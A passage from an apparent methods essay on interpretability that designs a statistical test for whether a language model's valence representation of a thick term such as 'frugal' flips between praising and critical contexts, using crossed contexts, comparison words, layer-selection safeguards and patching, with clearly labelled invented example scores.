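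Strongly positive or negative anchor words may not reveal a moderate error in the valence direction. Suppose the direction is off by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, and "kind" and "vicious" have true valence scores of +2 and −2 and formality scores of −0.8. Their measured valence scores are about +1.3 and −2.1, so both keep the correct sign, while "frugal" goes from +0.3 to −0.14. Milder anchors, such as "decent" and "mediocre", would be more likely to reveal the error.

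## Separating the word from the tone of its sentence

If the scores for "kind", "vicious" and "frugal" all drop in the same sentence, the sentence's tone is probably responsible. Tone could affect the scores a lot, because a text's vocabulary is often enough to predict the emotion people perceive in it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed this by repeating four published analyses of language models without using a language model.

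### Twelve emotions from averaged words

Barenholtz replaced the models' vectors with static embeddings and averaged them over the words in each text. This average doesn't depend on word order or context, so any success must come from the words each text contains.

One of the four analyses was the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which told Claude to write stories about an emotion without using its name or direct synonyms. Anthropic hadn't released the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written from the same prompt for a replication. Barenholtz learned a direction for each emotion much as Anthropic had, using stories on 75 of the 100 topics, and tested the directions on 188 stories on the other 25 topics.

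The three kinds of static embedding reached average AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a random story about an emotion scores higher for that emotion than a random story about a different one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing among twelve emotions with these embeddings gave the right answer for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Directions built from only the emotions' names, with no stories, still reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80.

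A text that avoids a word can still contain the words that usually appear near it. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest can avoid "desperate", but it can't easily avoid words like "job" and "arrest". The same was true of Reddit comments, which weren't written to avoid emotion words. In a collection labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

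A list of forbidden keywords is a weak control. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two with a photo and a small urn at one place. Classifiers trained on vectors from six models distinguished the emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly, and Keeman concludes that the models weren't just detecting keywords. That seems right if "keywords" means words like "devastated". But Keeman checked the scenes against lists of emotion and sentiment words, and "urn" can suggest grief without being on such a list.

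### Where language models did better

Barenholtz also tested a direction for pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) had learned it in 25 language models from 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 control sentences about topics such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. Tagliabue and colleagues also tried static embeddings on a harder task, with some conversations in which the user attacks the model and others in which the user describes their own suffering.

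| Test | Static embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pain against matched controls (AUC) | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Pain against intense positive experiences (AUC) | 0.66 to 0.71 | Separated in all 25 models |
| Attacks on the model minus the user's suffering (in standard deviations) | −0.44 to +0.30 | +1.03 |

The static embeddings did fairly well when the two groups of sentences used different words. They did badly at identifying who was being hurt, because both kinds of conversation describe suffering in similar words.

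Averaged word vectors can't provide some kinds of evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores changed with the dose, although the wording stayed almost the same. Averaged vectors also can't show whether a model uses a direction, because that requires an intervention. Barenholtz had no language model's scores for the 709 stories, so the emotion result doesn't show how much better a language model would have done.

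Valence seems to be one of the easiest things to infer from vocabulary, though this doesn't mean that language models track only vocabulary. The static embeddings that Hollowell averaged already contained much of the valence structure, but their correlation with arousal was only 0.18, compared with 0.67 two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-27B.

### From the sentence to the vector for "frugal"

These results are about whole texts, while the test for "frugal" takes its score at a single word. But a single word's vector also contains a lot of information about its neighbours. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained classifiers to predict properties of one word from the vector of another in sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge". In GPT, the left-to-right predecessor of GPT-2, the classifiers could use the vector of any word after the subject to predict almost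 perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, male or female, and animate or inanimate. The vector for the object ("judge") seemed to contain more information about the subject ("lawyer") than about the object itself. A score taken at "frugal" could likewise mostly reflect "hungry".

To find out how much of the score the vocabulary predicts, we can average the static valence of the other words:

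B(c) = (1/n) Σ_j (e_j − m₀)·v₀ / |v₀|

Here e_j is the static embedding of the j-th of the n other words in context c, and v₀ and m₀ are a valence direction and zero point learned from static embeddings. For a left-to-right model, B includes only the words before "frugal". Suppose B correlates at 0.8 with the model's scores for "frugal" across 200 sentences. The fixed valence of the other words then predicts 64% of the variation in the scores, and any flips in polarity may reflect only the tone of those words.

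They may also be real. People often criticise in gloomy sentences and praise in cheerful ones, so B would predict the scores even if the model tracked only the speaker's evaluation. A low correlation isn't conclusive either, because static embeddings can't capture the relief in "nobody went hungry". A language model can, and that relief could also affect its vector for "frugal".

### Gloomy praise and cheerful criticism

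We can separate the explanations with crossed contexts, in which praise and criticism each appear in gloomy and in cheerful sentences. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Tone | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortage had left Anna's family cold and frightened. Her job was to make the food last, and she was **frugal**. | Gloomy | Praise | +0.3 |
| A shortage had left Anna's family cold and frightened. Her job was to give everyone plenty to eat, and she was **frugal**. | Gloomy | Criticism | −0.5 |
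| A feast had put Anna's guests in a wonderful mood. Her job was to make the food last, and she was **frugal**. | Cheerful | Praise | +1.5 |
| A feast had put Anna's guests in a wonderful mood. Her job was to give everyone plenty to eat, and she was **frugal**. | Cheerful | Criticism | +0.7 |

The scores average +0.9 for praise and +0.1 for criticism, so the evaluation makes a difference of 0.8. They average +1.1 in the cheerful passages and −0.1 in the gloomy ones, so tone makes a difference of 1.2.

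Comparing only two passages could be very misleading. From the cheerful praise to the gloomy criticism, the score falls by 2 and changes sign, and a reader might attribute all of that to the evaluation. From the gloomy praise to the cheerful criticism, it rises by 0.4, so a reader might think the model had failed to detect the criticism at all. Comparing all four passages shows that the evaluation affects the score but doesn't change its sign on average. The sign changes in the shortage passages only because their gloomy tone has already brought the score close to zero.

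Each opening appears with both jobs, so its tone cancels when we compare praise with criticism. The jobs still differ in wording, but "plenty to eat" is more pleasant than "make the food last", so that phrase's tone should raise the score where the evaluation lowers it. Researchers can check this with B before they run the model. Klafka and Ettinger similarly made sure that the static embeddings of the other words predicted their answers no better than chance.

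A real study would need many scenes and jobs, and human ratings for every passage. Some readers of the second passage may think Anna is right to be frugal during a shortage, whatever her job is.

Swapping good and bad events isn't enough to separate a word from the tone of its sentence, because the events have to be described in different words. Venkatesh's comparison of good-news and bad-news versions of the same prompt has this problem, though it helps separate valence from topic. Wolfe and Caliskan's matching and clashing templates had a different problem, because each word's usual rating determined its template.

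Tagliabue and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a crossed design. They took 60 conversations in which the user insults, belittles or harshly criticises the model, and redirected the same words at the user, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Scores on the pain direction fell by 0.39 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with only 0.10 to 0.14 for negative emotion. In 19 of the conversations they had to change slightly more than the target of the insult, but leaving those out hardly reduced the drop. This result shows that at least some directions respond to more than vocabulary.

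*Structured but Silent* (2026) provides similar evidence from a very different task. It describes classifiers that use the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, these classifiers identified the capability at issue 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that had only the text.

### "Danish" in place of "frugal"

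Crossed contexts require new sentences. A non-evaluative comparison word can be used with any sentence, including one that wasn't written for the test. Let w be "frugal", u the comparison word "Danish", c₁ the sentence about the house and c₂ the sentence about the hungry guests. The contrast is

D = [s(w,c₁) − s(w,c₂)] − [s(u,c₁) − s(u,c₂)]

With invented scores:

| Word | They paid off the house early because she was ___ | The guests went home hungry because she was ___ | Shift |
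|---|---|---|---|
| frugal | +0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Danish | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

D is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The score for "frugal" changes sign, but the score for "Danish", which is neither a virtue nor a vice in either sentence, shifts nine-tenths as far in the same direction.

We can correct the sign in the same way. Suppose "Danish" scores 0 in a neutral sentence, which means the sentence about the guests lowers its score by 0.4. Adding 0.4 back to the score for "frugal" gives +0.2, so the sign no longer flips.

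D can also be larger than the original shift. If "frugal" falls from +0.6 in the sentence about the Master's debts to −0.1 in the one about hospitality, its shift is 0.7. If "Danish" rises from 0 to +0.3 between the same sentences, D is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, because the pleasant tone of the hospitality sentence had offset part of the fall in "frugal".

To see when this works, we can write the score as

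s(w,c) = a(w) + k t(c) + e(w,c)

where a(w) is the word's usual valence, t(c) is the tone of the context, k is the share of the tone that leaks in, and e(w,c) is whatever is specific to this word in this context. Subtracting one context from the other removes a(w), and subtracting the comparison word removes k t(c). Only differences in e remain.

The calculation works only if both words absorb the same share of the tone. If "frugal" absorbs half of it and "Danish" absorbs 40%, a difference in tone of 2 adds 0.2 to D that doesn't come from evaluation. The comparison words should therefore be adjectives about as common as "frugal". Researchers should use ten or more, and also compute D for each comparison word, using the others as its comparisons. If words like "tall" and "Danish" often get values as large as the one for "frugal", the result for "frugal" is probably noise.

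### When the comparison word becomes a complaint

"The guests went home hungry because she was Danish" sounds like an insult to Danish hospitality. Readers look for a reason after "because", so a word with no evaluation of its own can acquire one there. A comparison word that does this can hide a real reversal in "frugal". For example, if "frugal" drops by 1.0 and "Danish" drops by 0.9, with 0.4 of that due to tone and 0.5 to the new insult, the change specific to "frugal" is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, but D is only 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1.

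A sentence can make a neutral comparison word sound like a fault, especially after "because", so it is risky to rely on one word. In the passages about Anna, "and she was Danish" is odd, but it implies less blame for being Danish than "because she was Danish" does. Raters can judge whether the speaker uses the comparison word to praise or criticise, and researchers can discard words that aren't neutral in a given context. It helps to choose several unrelated words, since a sentence that makes "Danish" sound like a fault is unlikely to do the same to "tall" and "seated".

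Researchers can also score a comparison word whose evaluation is fixed. "Cruel" would be a criticism of Anna in all four passages, so a change in its score would mostly reflect tone. Another control is to score the word just before the target, since models store sentiment even at commas and names. But the vector there may contain a prediction of the next word, so this shouldn't be the only control.

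### Regression and the danger of controlling for too much

With many sentences, researchers can estimate the effects of tone and evaluation together:

s_i = β₀ + β₁T_i + β₂E_i + error

For sentence i, s_i is the model's score for "frugal", T_i is the tone of the other words, and E_i is the human rating of whether the speaker uses "frugal" to praise or criticise. The coefficient β₂ estimates how much s_i changes with E_i when T_i stays the same.

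The regression also needs crossed contexts. If T and E correlate at r, the variance of the estimate of β₂ is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. In ordinary sentences r might be 0.9, which multiplies the variance by 5.3, so researchers would need about five times as many sentences for the same precision. In a balanced crossed design r is close to zero, so controlling for tone adds almost no variance.

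A more basic objection is that "frugal" expresses criticism only because of its context. If we remove everything the context contributes, we will also remove the criticism and wrongly conclude that the model never represented it.

Over-control of this kind does happen. Tagliabue and colleagues built a pain direction by subtracting the average of control sentences that included sentences about fear. This removed much of what pain and fear have in common, so the pain direction looked nearly unrelated to a fear direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.12. When they built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity was 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static embeddings, where the similarity in GloVe rose from 0.05 to 0.61.

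We should control for the tone of the context but not for the rest of its content. In the passages about Anna, the shortage or the feast supplies most of the tone, and her job determines whether frugality is a fault. B is a suitable measure of T because it averages the fixed valence of single words, which doesn't depend on whether frugality suits the job. People could also rate how pleasant each passage is with the last word blanked out. Their ratings of the speaker's attitude and the model's own score for the whole passage are unsuitable because both may include the criticism we want to detect. The contrast D is also fairly safe, since a job that makes frugality a fault doesn't usually make it a fault to be Danish.

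Barenholtz used a more drastic control on place names, which could easily remove too much here. The control predicts each of the model's vectors from static embeddings, subtracts the prediction, and tests what is left. In Llama-2-7B, the share of the variation in latitude and longitude that a linear model could explain fell from 88% to between 27% and 39%. Two checks made this drop convincing, as neither removing an equally large random part of the vectors nor using the static embeddings of the wrong names changed the share much.

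For "frugal", the same procedure would subtract everything that the average embedding of the other words predicts, not just their valence. That average differs between "make the food last" and "give everyone plenty to eat", so it is enough to tell which job Anna has, and therefore whether the speaker is praising or criticising her. The procedure could remove a real reversal from the vector for "frugal" and still pass both checks. Controlling for the single number B is much less likely to remove a real reversal.

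## A complete test for one word, step by step

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the whole test for any thick term, though a few studies come close to doing one half of it.

Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, ran something like the human half of this test. Students judged English words first alone and later in two sentences each, with instructions to rate the highlighted word rather than the mood of the sentence. Their choice among "positive", "negative", "both" and "neither" changed in 56.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for four control words whose sentences were meant to preserve the usual reading. Some of the words changed meaning altogether, but students' choices also changed in 62.4% of cases for the 17 words whose sentences only reframed the evaluation. The students judged emotional associations rather than praise and criticism, and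 the study didn't examine any model's vectors.

*SensePOLAR* (2023) takes BERT's vector for a word in a sentence and scores it on axes between opposite word senses. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, use BERT's vectors to map how people use a word in conversation, for philosophers who want to improve our concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto moral axes learned from short scenarios. None of these compares a thick term's scores in praising and critical sentences with human ratings of those sentences, so the complete test has been designed but not run.

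### The order of the steps

Researchers should finish the first five steps before they compute any score for "frugal".

1. Choose "frugal", its comparison words and the anchor words, all of which the tokenizer should keep whole.
2. Write sentences that put the deciding context before the target, and cross praise and criticism with cheerful and gloomy openings.
3. Ask people whether the speaker uses the word to praise or criticise, and drop sentences that they don't read as intended.
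4. Learn a valence direction and a zero point in each layer from thin terms, with "good" and "bad" in the same sentences.
5. Choose the main layer using other words, and write down that choice, the zero point and the criteria for each verdict.
6. Score every word in every sentence and every layer.
7. Check the anchor words, and check that the method detects a flip in "Don't doubt it".
8. Compute the contrast D, and compare the scores for "frugal" with the ratings.
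9. If "frugal" flips, test whether the model uses the change.

### Choosing the words

Reuter and colleagues identify evaluative adjectives by counting how often writers put "truly" or "really" in front of them. "Truly honest" sounds natural, but "truly sunny" is odd. For each of 45 adjectives, they divided its rate with each modifier by the average rate for all 45, then averaged the two results:

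eval(x) = ½ [truly(x) / average truly + really(x) / average really]

In a large corpus of American English, "generous" follows "truly" 0.56 times per thousand uses and "really" 3.29 times. Its score is the mean of these two rates after each is divided by the average for all 45 adjectives (about 0.84 for "truly" and 5.60 for "really"), which gives ½ (0.67 + 0.59) = 0.63. Adjectives above 0.75 were probably evaluative, and those below 0.3 probably weren't.

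A statistical model based on this score classified 39 of 43 adjectives correctly, after Reuter and colleagues left out two with extreme scores. It misclassified "cruel", which scored 0.56, as non-evaluative. "Lewd", which they tested separately, scored only 0.25, so the method would exclude one of the philosophers' main examples. The choice of corpus also matters, as "generous" scored 1.51 on Reddit.

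They didn't test "frugal" or "stingy", and the method is unreliable for rare words. If a corpus had only 1,000 uses of "frugal", a single extra "truly frugal" would raise its score by about 0.6. A low score is therefore a poor reason to drop "frugal". The method is more useful for screening comparison words, since a word with a high score may not be neutral. For example, "loud" scored 1.02, although Reuter and colleagues had listed it as purely descriptive.

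What the adjective describes also matters. Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, analysed about 18,000 Reddit sentences with pairs of adjectives such as "generous and friendly". An adjective was more likely to be evaluative when it described something animate, especially if the paired adjective was positive. The difference disappeared when the paired adjective was very negative. The study looked at which adjectives people apply to which things, so it doesn't show that "frugal" is less evaluative when it describes a meal than a person. But "a frugal meal" may just mean a simple one, so it would be safer to make every test sentence about a person.

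"Stingy" is a good control because it describes similar behaviour to "frugal" but is normally a criticism whatever the person's job, so its score should stay negative. "Generous" may not have a fixed polarity in these sentences. If the Master's main job is to pay off debts, "this Master is generous" sounds like a complaint. If raters hear "generous" as praise in every context, it can serve as a fixed positive control. Otherwise it can be even more useful, because "generous" and "frugal" should then move in opposite directions between the same two contexts, which can't be explained by a tone that affects both words equally.

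### How many sentences and raters

In crossed contexts, each opening appears once with praise and once with criticism, so the basic unit of evidence is the difference between its two scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of those differences and δ the average difference we want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number of openings is roughly

n = 7.84 σ² / δ²

If δ is half of σ, n is about 32, which means 64 sentences. Half of the openings should be cheerful and half gloomy.

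Twenty raters per sentence would be a reasonable starting point, though a pilot study should check whether that makes the ratings reliable enough. Öhman and Mohammad had a median of 17 answers per item. Twenty raters for each of 64 sentences means 1,280 answers, which requires 1,280 people if each sees "frugal" only once, or 320 if each rates it in four sentences with different openings. People who see the word four times would be more likely to guess the purpose of the study, so the sentences should be mixed with many about other words. Öhman and Mohammad put at least eight other items between repeats of a word.

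Each sentence needs more than one answer. About a fifth of the judgments on their control words changed, even though the sentences were meant to keep each word's usual reading.

### Choosing a layer without choosing the result

A model with 32 layers gives researchers 32 chances to find a flip. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

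Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the real chance is lower, but it would still be 34% if the 32 layers were equivalent to only eight independent tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a BERT model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some principal components of its layers still correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the usual 5% significance level. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotions in a dead salmon.) Correcting for the number of tests removes this kind of error.

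The simplest protection is to choose the layer using different data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tries all 32 layers of a model on training examples alone, so the test results can't influence the choice. For "frugal", researchers could choose the layer whose scores for other thick terms, such as "dainty", "chaste" and "extravagant", best match human ratings of those terms in context. Ratings of isolated words would be less suitable because they might favour a layer where context has little effect.

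Choosing the best layer on the test data doesn't always do much harm. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), it raised average accuracy on each task by only 0.001 to 0.019. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the chosen layer performed within 0.006 of the best one on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these figures measure how well a method works on large test sets, where a small gain in accuracy is harmless. When the test is of one word, a small change in the score for "frugal" can move it across zero.

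The data for choosing a layer should contain equal amounts of praise and criticism, because a layer chosen mostly on praise could be a poor place to detect criticism. In Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found that positive emotion words were easier to read from early layers and negative ones from late layers. Venkatesh found the reverse order by patching, but the two studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

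Researchers should still report every layer, using a separate direction for each, since *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that the valence direction can differ between layers. A flip that appears at layer 14 but not at 13 or 15 would be suspicious, because each layer only adds to the vector from the previous one. To test for a flip anywhere in the model, researchers can swap the "praise" and "criticism" labels within randomly chosen openings, record the largest D in any layer, and repeat this many times. The largest D under the original labels is notable only if few of the shuffled maxima are as large.

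### Comparing scores with ratings

A correlation across words, such as the 0.71 that *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports, can be high even if the score for "frugal" never changes. The test should use the correlation between the scores for "frugal" and its ratings across sentences. If researchers test several words, they should first subtract each word's average score and average rating. Otherwise, the difference between "generous" and "cruel" would dominate the result. Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences, as Erk and Apidianaki do, is sensible for measuring its usual valence, but it removes most of the effect of context.

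For small datasets, where significance tests are unreliable, Erk and Apidianaki also compare the order of pairs instead of using correlations. For "frugal", researchers could count how often the score is higher in a sentence of praise than in a sentence of criticism.

With many raters, it is tempting to treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence about the model. But 20 people who rate the same sentence are all compared with the same model score. A statistical model with random effects takes this into account:

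y_ir = β₀ + β₁s_i + β₂T_i + u_i + a_r + error

Here y_ir is rater r's answer for sentence i, s_i is the model's score, and T_i is the tone of the other words. The random effect u_i accounts for people rating a sentence higher than its score and tone predict, and a_r accounts for some raters being harsher than others. β₁ shows how closely the ratings follow the model's scores. Adding a random effect for each opening is also useful, because its two sentences share most of their words.

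Ignoring u_i can make the results look much more precise than they are. With 64 sentences, 20 raters per sentence, and a variance of 1 both between sentences and between answers to the same sentence, the standard error of the average rating is √(1/64 + 1/1,280) ≈ 0.13. If we treated all 1,280 answers as independent, we would get √(2/1,280) ≈ 0.04. Öhman and Mohammad handled a similar problem by adjusting their standard errors for repeated answers from the same person and about the same word.

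This regression shows whether scores follow ratings, but not whether the scores cross zero. For that, researchers need intervals for the average score in praise and in criticism, and these should include uncertainty about the valence direction. One way to get them is to:

1. draw a new set of seed words at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, and relearn the direction and zero point;
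2. draw a new set of openings in the same way, always keeping an opening's two sentences together;
3. recompute the averages and D.

After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Resampling only the sentences would ignore the uncertainty in the direction.

Finally, researchers can run the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights. If B is the number of copies and k of them give a D at least as large as the real one, then

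p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random copies match the real result, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. This test is hard to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that classifiers for film-review sentiment beat guessing in every layer of a trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions, probably because even random layers preserve much of the information in the vocabulary. For "frugal", it would be best to keep the trained static embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. The random copies would then still mix the tone of other words into the vector, but they wouldn't have learned that frugality is a fault in a host.

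### What counts as each result

In this table, "above" or "below" zero means the whole interval is on that side of zero. Averages for "frugal" are corrected for tone by subtracting the change in the comparison words.

| Verdict | "Frugal" | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Above zero in praise and below zero in criticism, with D above zero | Anchors keep their order, and "stingy" stays negative |
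| Shift without a flip | D above zero, but both averages on the positive side | Anchors keep their order, and "stingy" stays negative |
| Leaked tone | D near zero, even if the uncorrected score changes sign | Comparison words move about as far as "frugal" |
| Failed direction | Any pattern | "Good" and "bad" change places or get nearly the same score |
| No effect | D near zero, and the uncorrected score hardly moves | Anchors keep their order, and the method detects the flip in "doubt" |

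"Near zero" needs a definition in advance, such as an interval that lies entirely within a tenth of the usual gap between "good" and "bad". A wide interval that includes zero may also include a large shift, so it isn't evidence of no effect. If D is clearly above zero but the interval for the average in criticism includes zero, the word's valence has shifted, but it's unclear whether it has flipped.

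### Eight invented sentences

In these sentences, Anna's job is either to make the food last or to give everyone plenty to eat. The sentences combine these two jobs with four openings, two gloomy and two cheerful. Human ratings range from −3 to +3, and the comparison words average zero in neutral sentences. All the numbers are invented.

| Opening | Job | Human rating | "Frugal" | Comparison words | Corrected "frugal" |
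|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Make it last | +2.0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Shortage | Give plenty | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Flood | Make it last | +1.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Flood | Give plenty | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Feast | Make it last | +2.5 | +1.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Feast | Give plenty | −2.0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Wedding | Make it last | +2.0 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
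| Wedding | Give plenty | −1.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The first step is to check the anchors. Suppose "good" averages +1.9 in the sentences about making food last and +1.8 in the others, while "bad" averages −1.8 and −1.7. The direction still separates "good" from "bad" in both sets. "Stingy" averages −1.5 and −1.6, so it stays negative.

The uncorrected score for "frugal" averages +1.0 in praise and −0.6 in criticism, a shift of 1.6. The comparison words average −0.1 in praise and 0 in criticism, a shift of −0.1. The contrast D is 1.6 − (−0.1) = 1.7. For "stingy", D is only 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.

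The correlation between the uncorrected scores and the ratings is 0.90, and correcting for tone raises it to 0.98. The correction matters more among the four critical sentences. The feast sentence has the harshest rating, −2.0, but the highest uncorrected score, −0.3, because its cheerful opening raises it. After the correction, its score is tied for the lowest.

So far, this looks like a flip. The corrected average in criticism is −0.6, and the variation among the four openings gives it a standard error of about 0.12. An interval of two standard errors in each direction runs from −0.84 to −0.36, which is entirely negative.

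But suppose that relearning the direction from resampled seed words adds a standard error of 0.35. The combined standard error is then √(0.12² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.37, and the interval for criticism becomes −1.34 to +0.14. If D has a combined standard error of 0.35, its interval is 1.0 to 2.4. The word still shifts with context, because D's interval excludes zero, but its sign in criticism is undecided, because that interval includes zero.

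More sentences wouldn't settle the sign, because the error from the seed words alone gives an interval of −1.3 to +0.1. Four times as many seed words would roughly halve that error. If the average stayed at −0.6, the interval would then be about −1.0 to −0.2, and the verdict would be a flip.

Eight sentences are enough only for a pilot. With four openings, there are 16 ways to swap the labels, so a one-sided shuffling test can't give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06. Standard errors estimated from only four openings are also rough.

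### Testing whether the model uses the change

If "frugal" flips, researchers can use patching, as with the Master's sentences, to check whether the model uses the change. They would copy the valence component of "frugal" from the shortage sentence in which Anna must give everyone plenty into the one in which she must make the food last. If this made the model more likely to complete "Overall, Anna did her job very" with "badly", the model would be using that component.

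Both sentences have the same gloomy opening, so its tone is unlikely to explain the effect. Changing the vector by the same amount in a random direction should have a much smaller effect, as should making the same change along the valence direction at the comparison word "Danish". If the change at "Danish" had the same effect, the model would be responding to valence at that position in general rather than to an evaluation of Anna's frugality.

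The layer with the clearest scores may be the wrong place to intervene. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), adding an emotion direction at the layer where a classifier detected emotion best had no more effect on the model Qwen2.5-Omni than adding a random direction. Adding it at several middle-to-late layers had about 26 times the effect, though part of that difference may come from using several layers instead of one. Researchers should use words such as "good" and "bad" to choose which layers to patch before they try "frugal".

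Researchers should also be careful when counting how often an intervention or a change of context reverses the model's response. Venkatesh gave three models good-news, bad-news and neutral versions of the same message, such as being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected, or just receiving an email about it. The likely next words moved in the right direction for both kinds of news in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases. But multiplying the separate success rates for good and bad news gives 70%, 79% and 85%, so the count of reversals adds almost no information. For "frugal", researchers should report how often patching makes responses less favourable, how often the opposite patch makes them more favourable, and how often both work for the same opening.

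If patching has no effect, the flip could still be real, because later positions can draw directly on the words about Anna's job instead of on "frugal". Patching the valence component at those words too would show whether the model gets the criticism from there.
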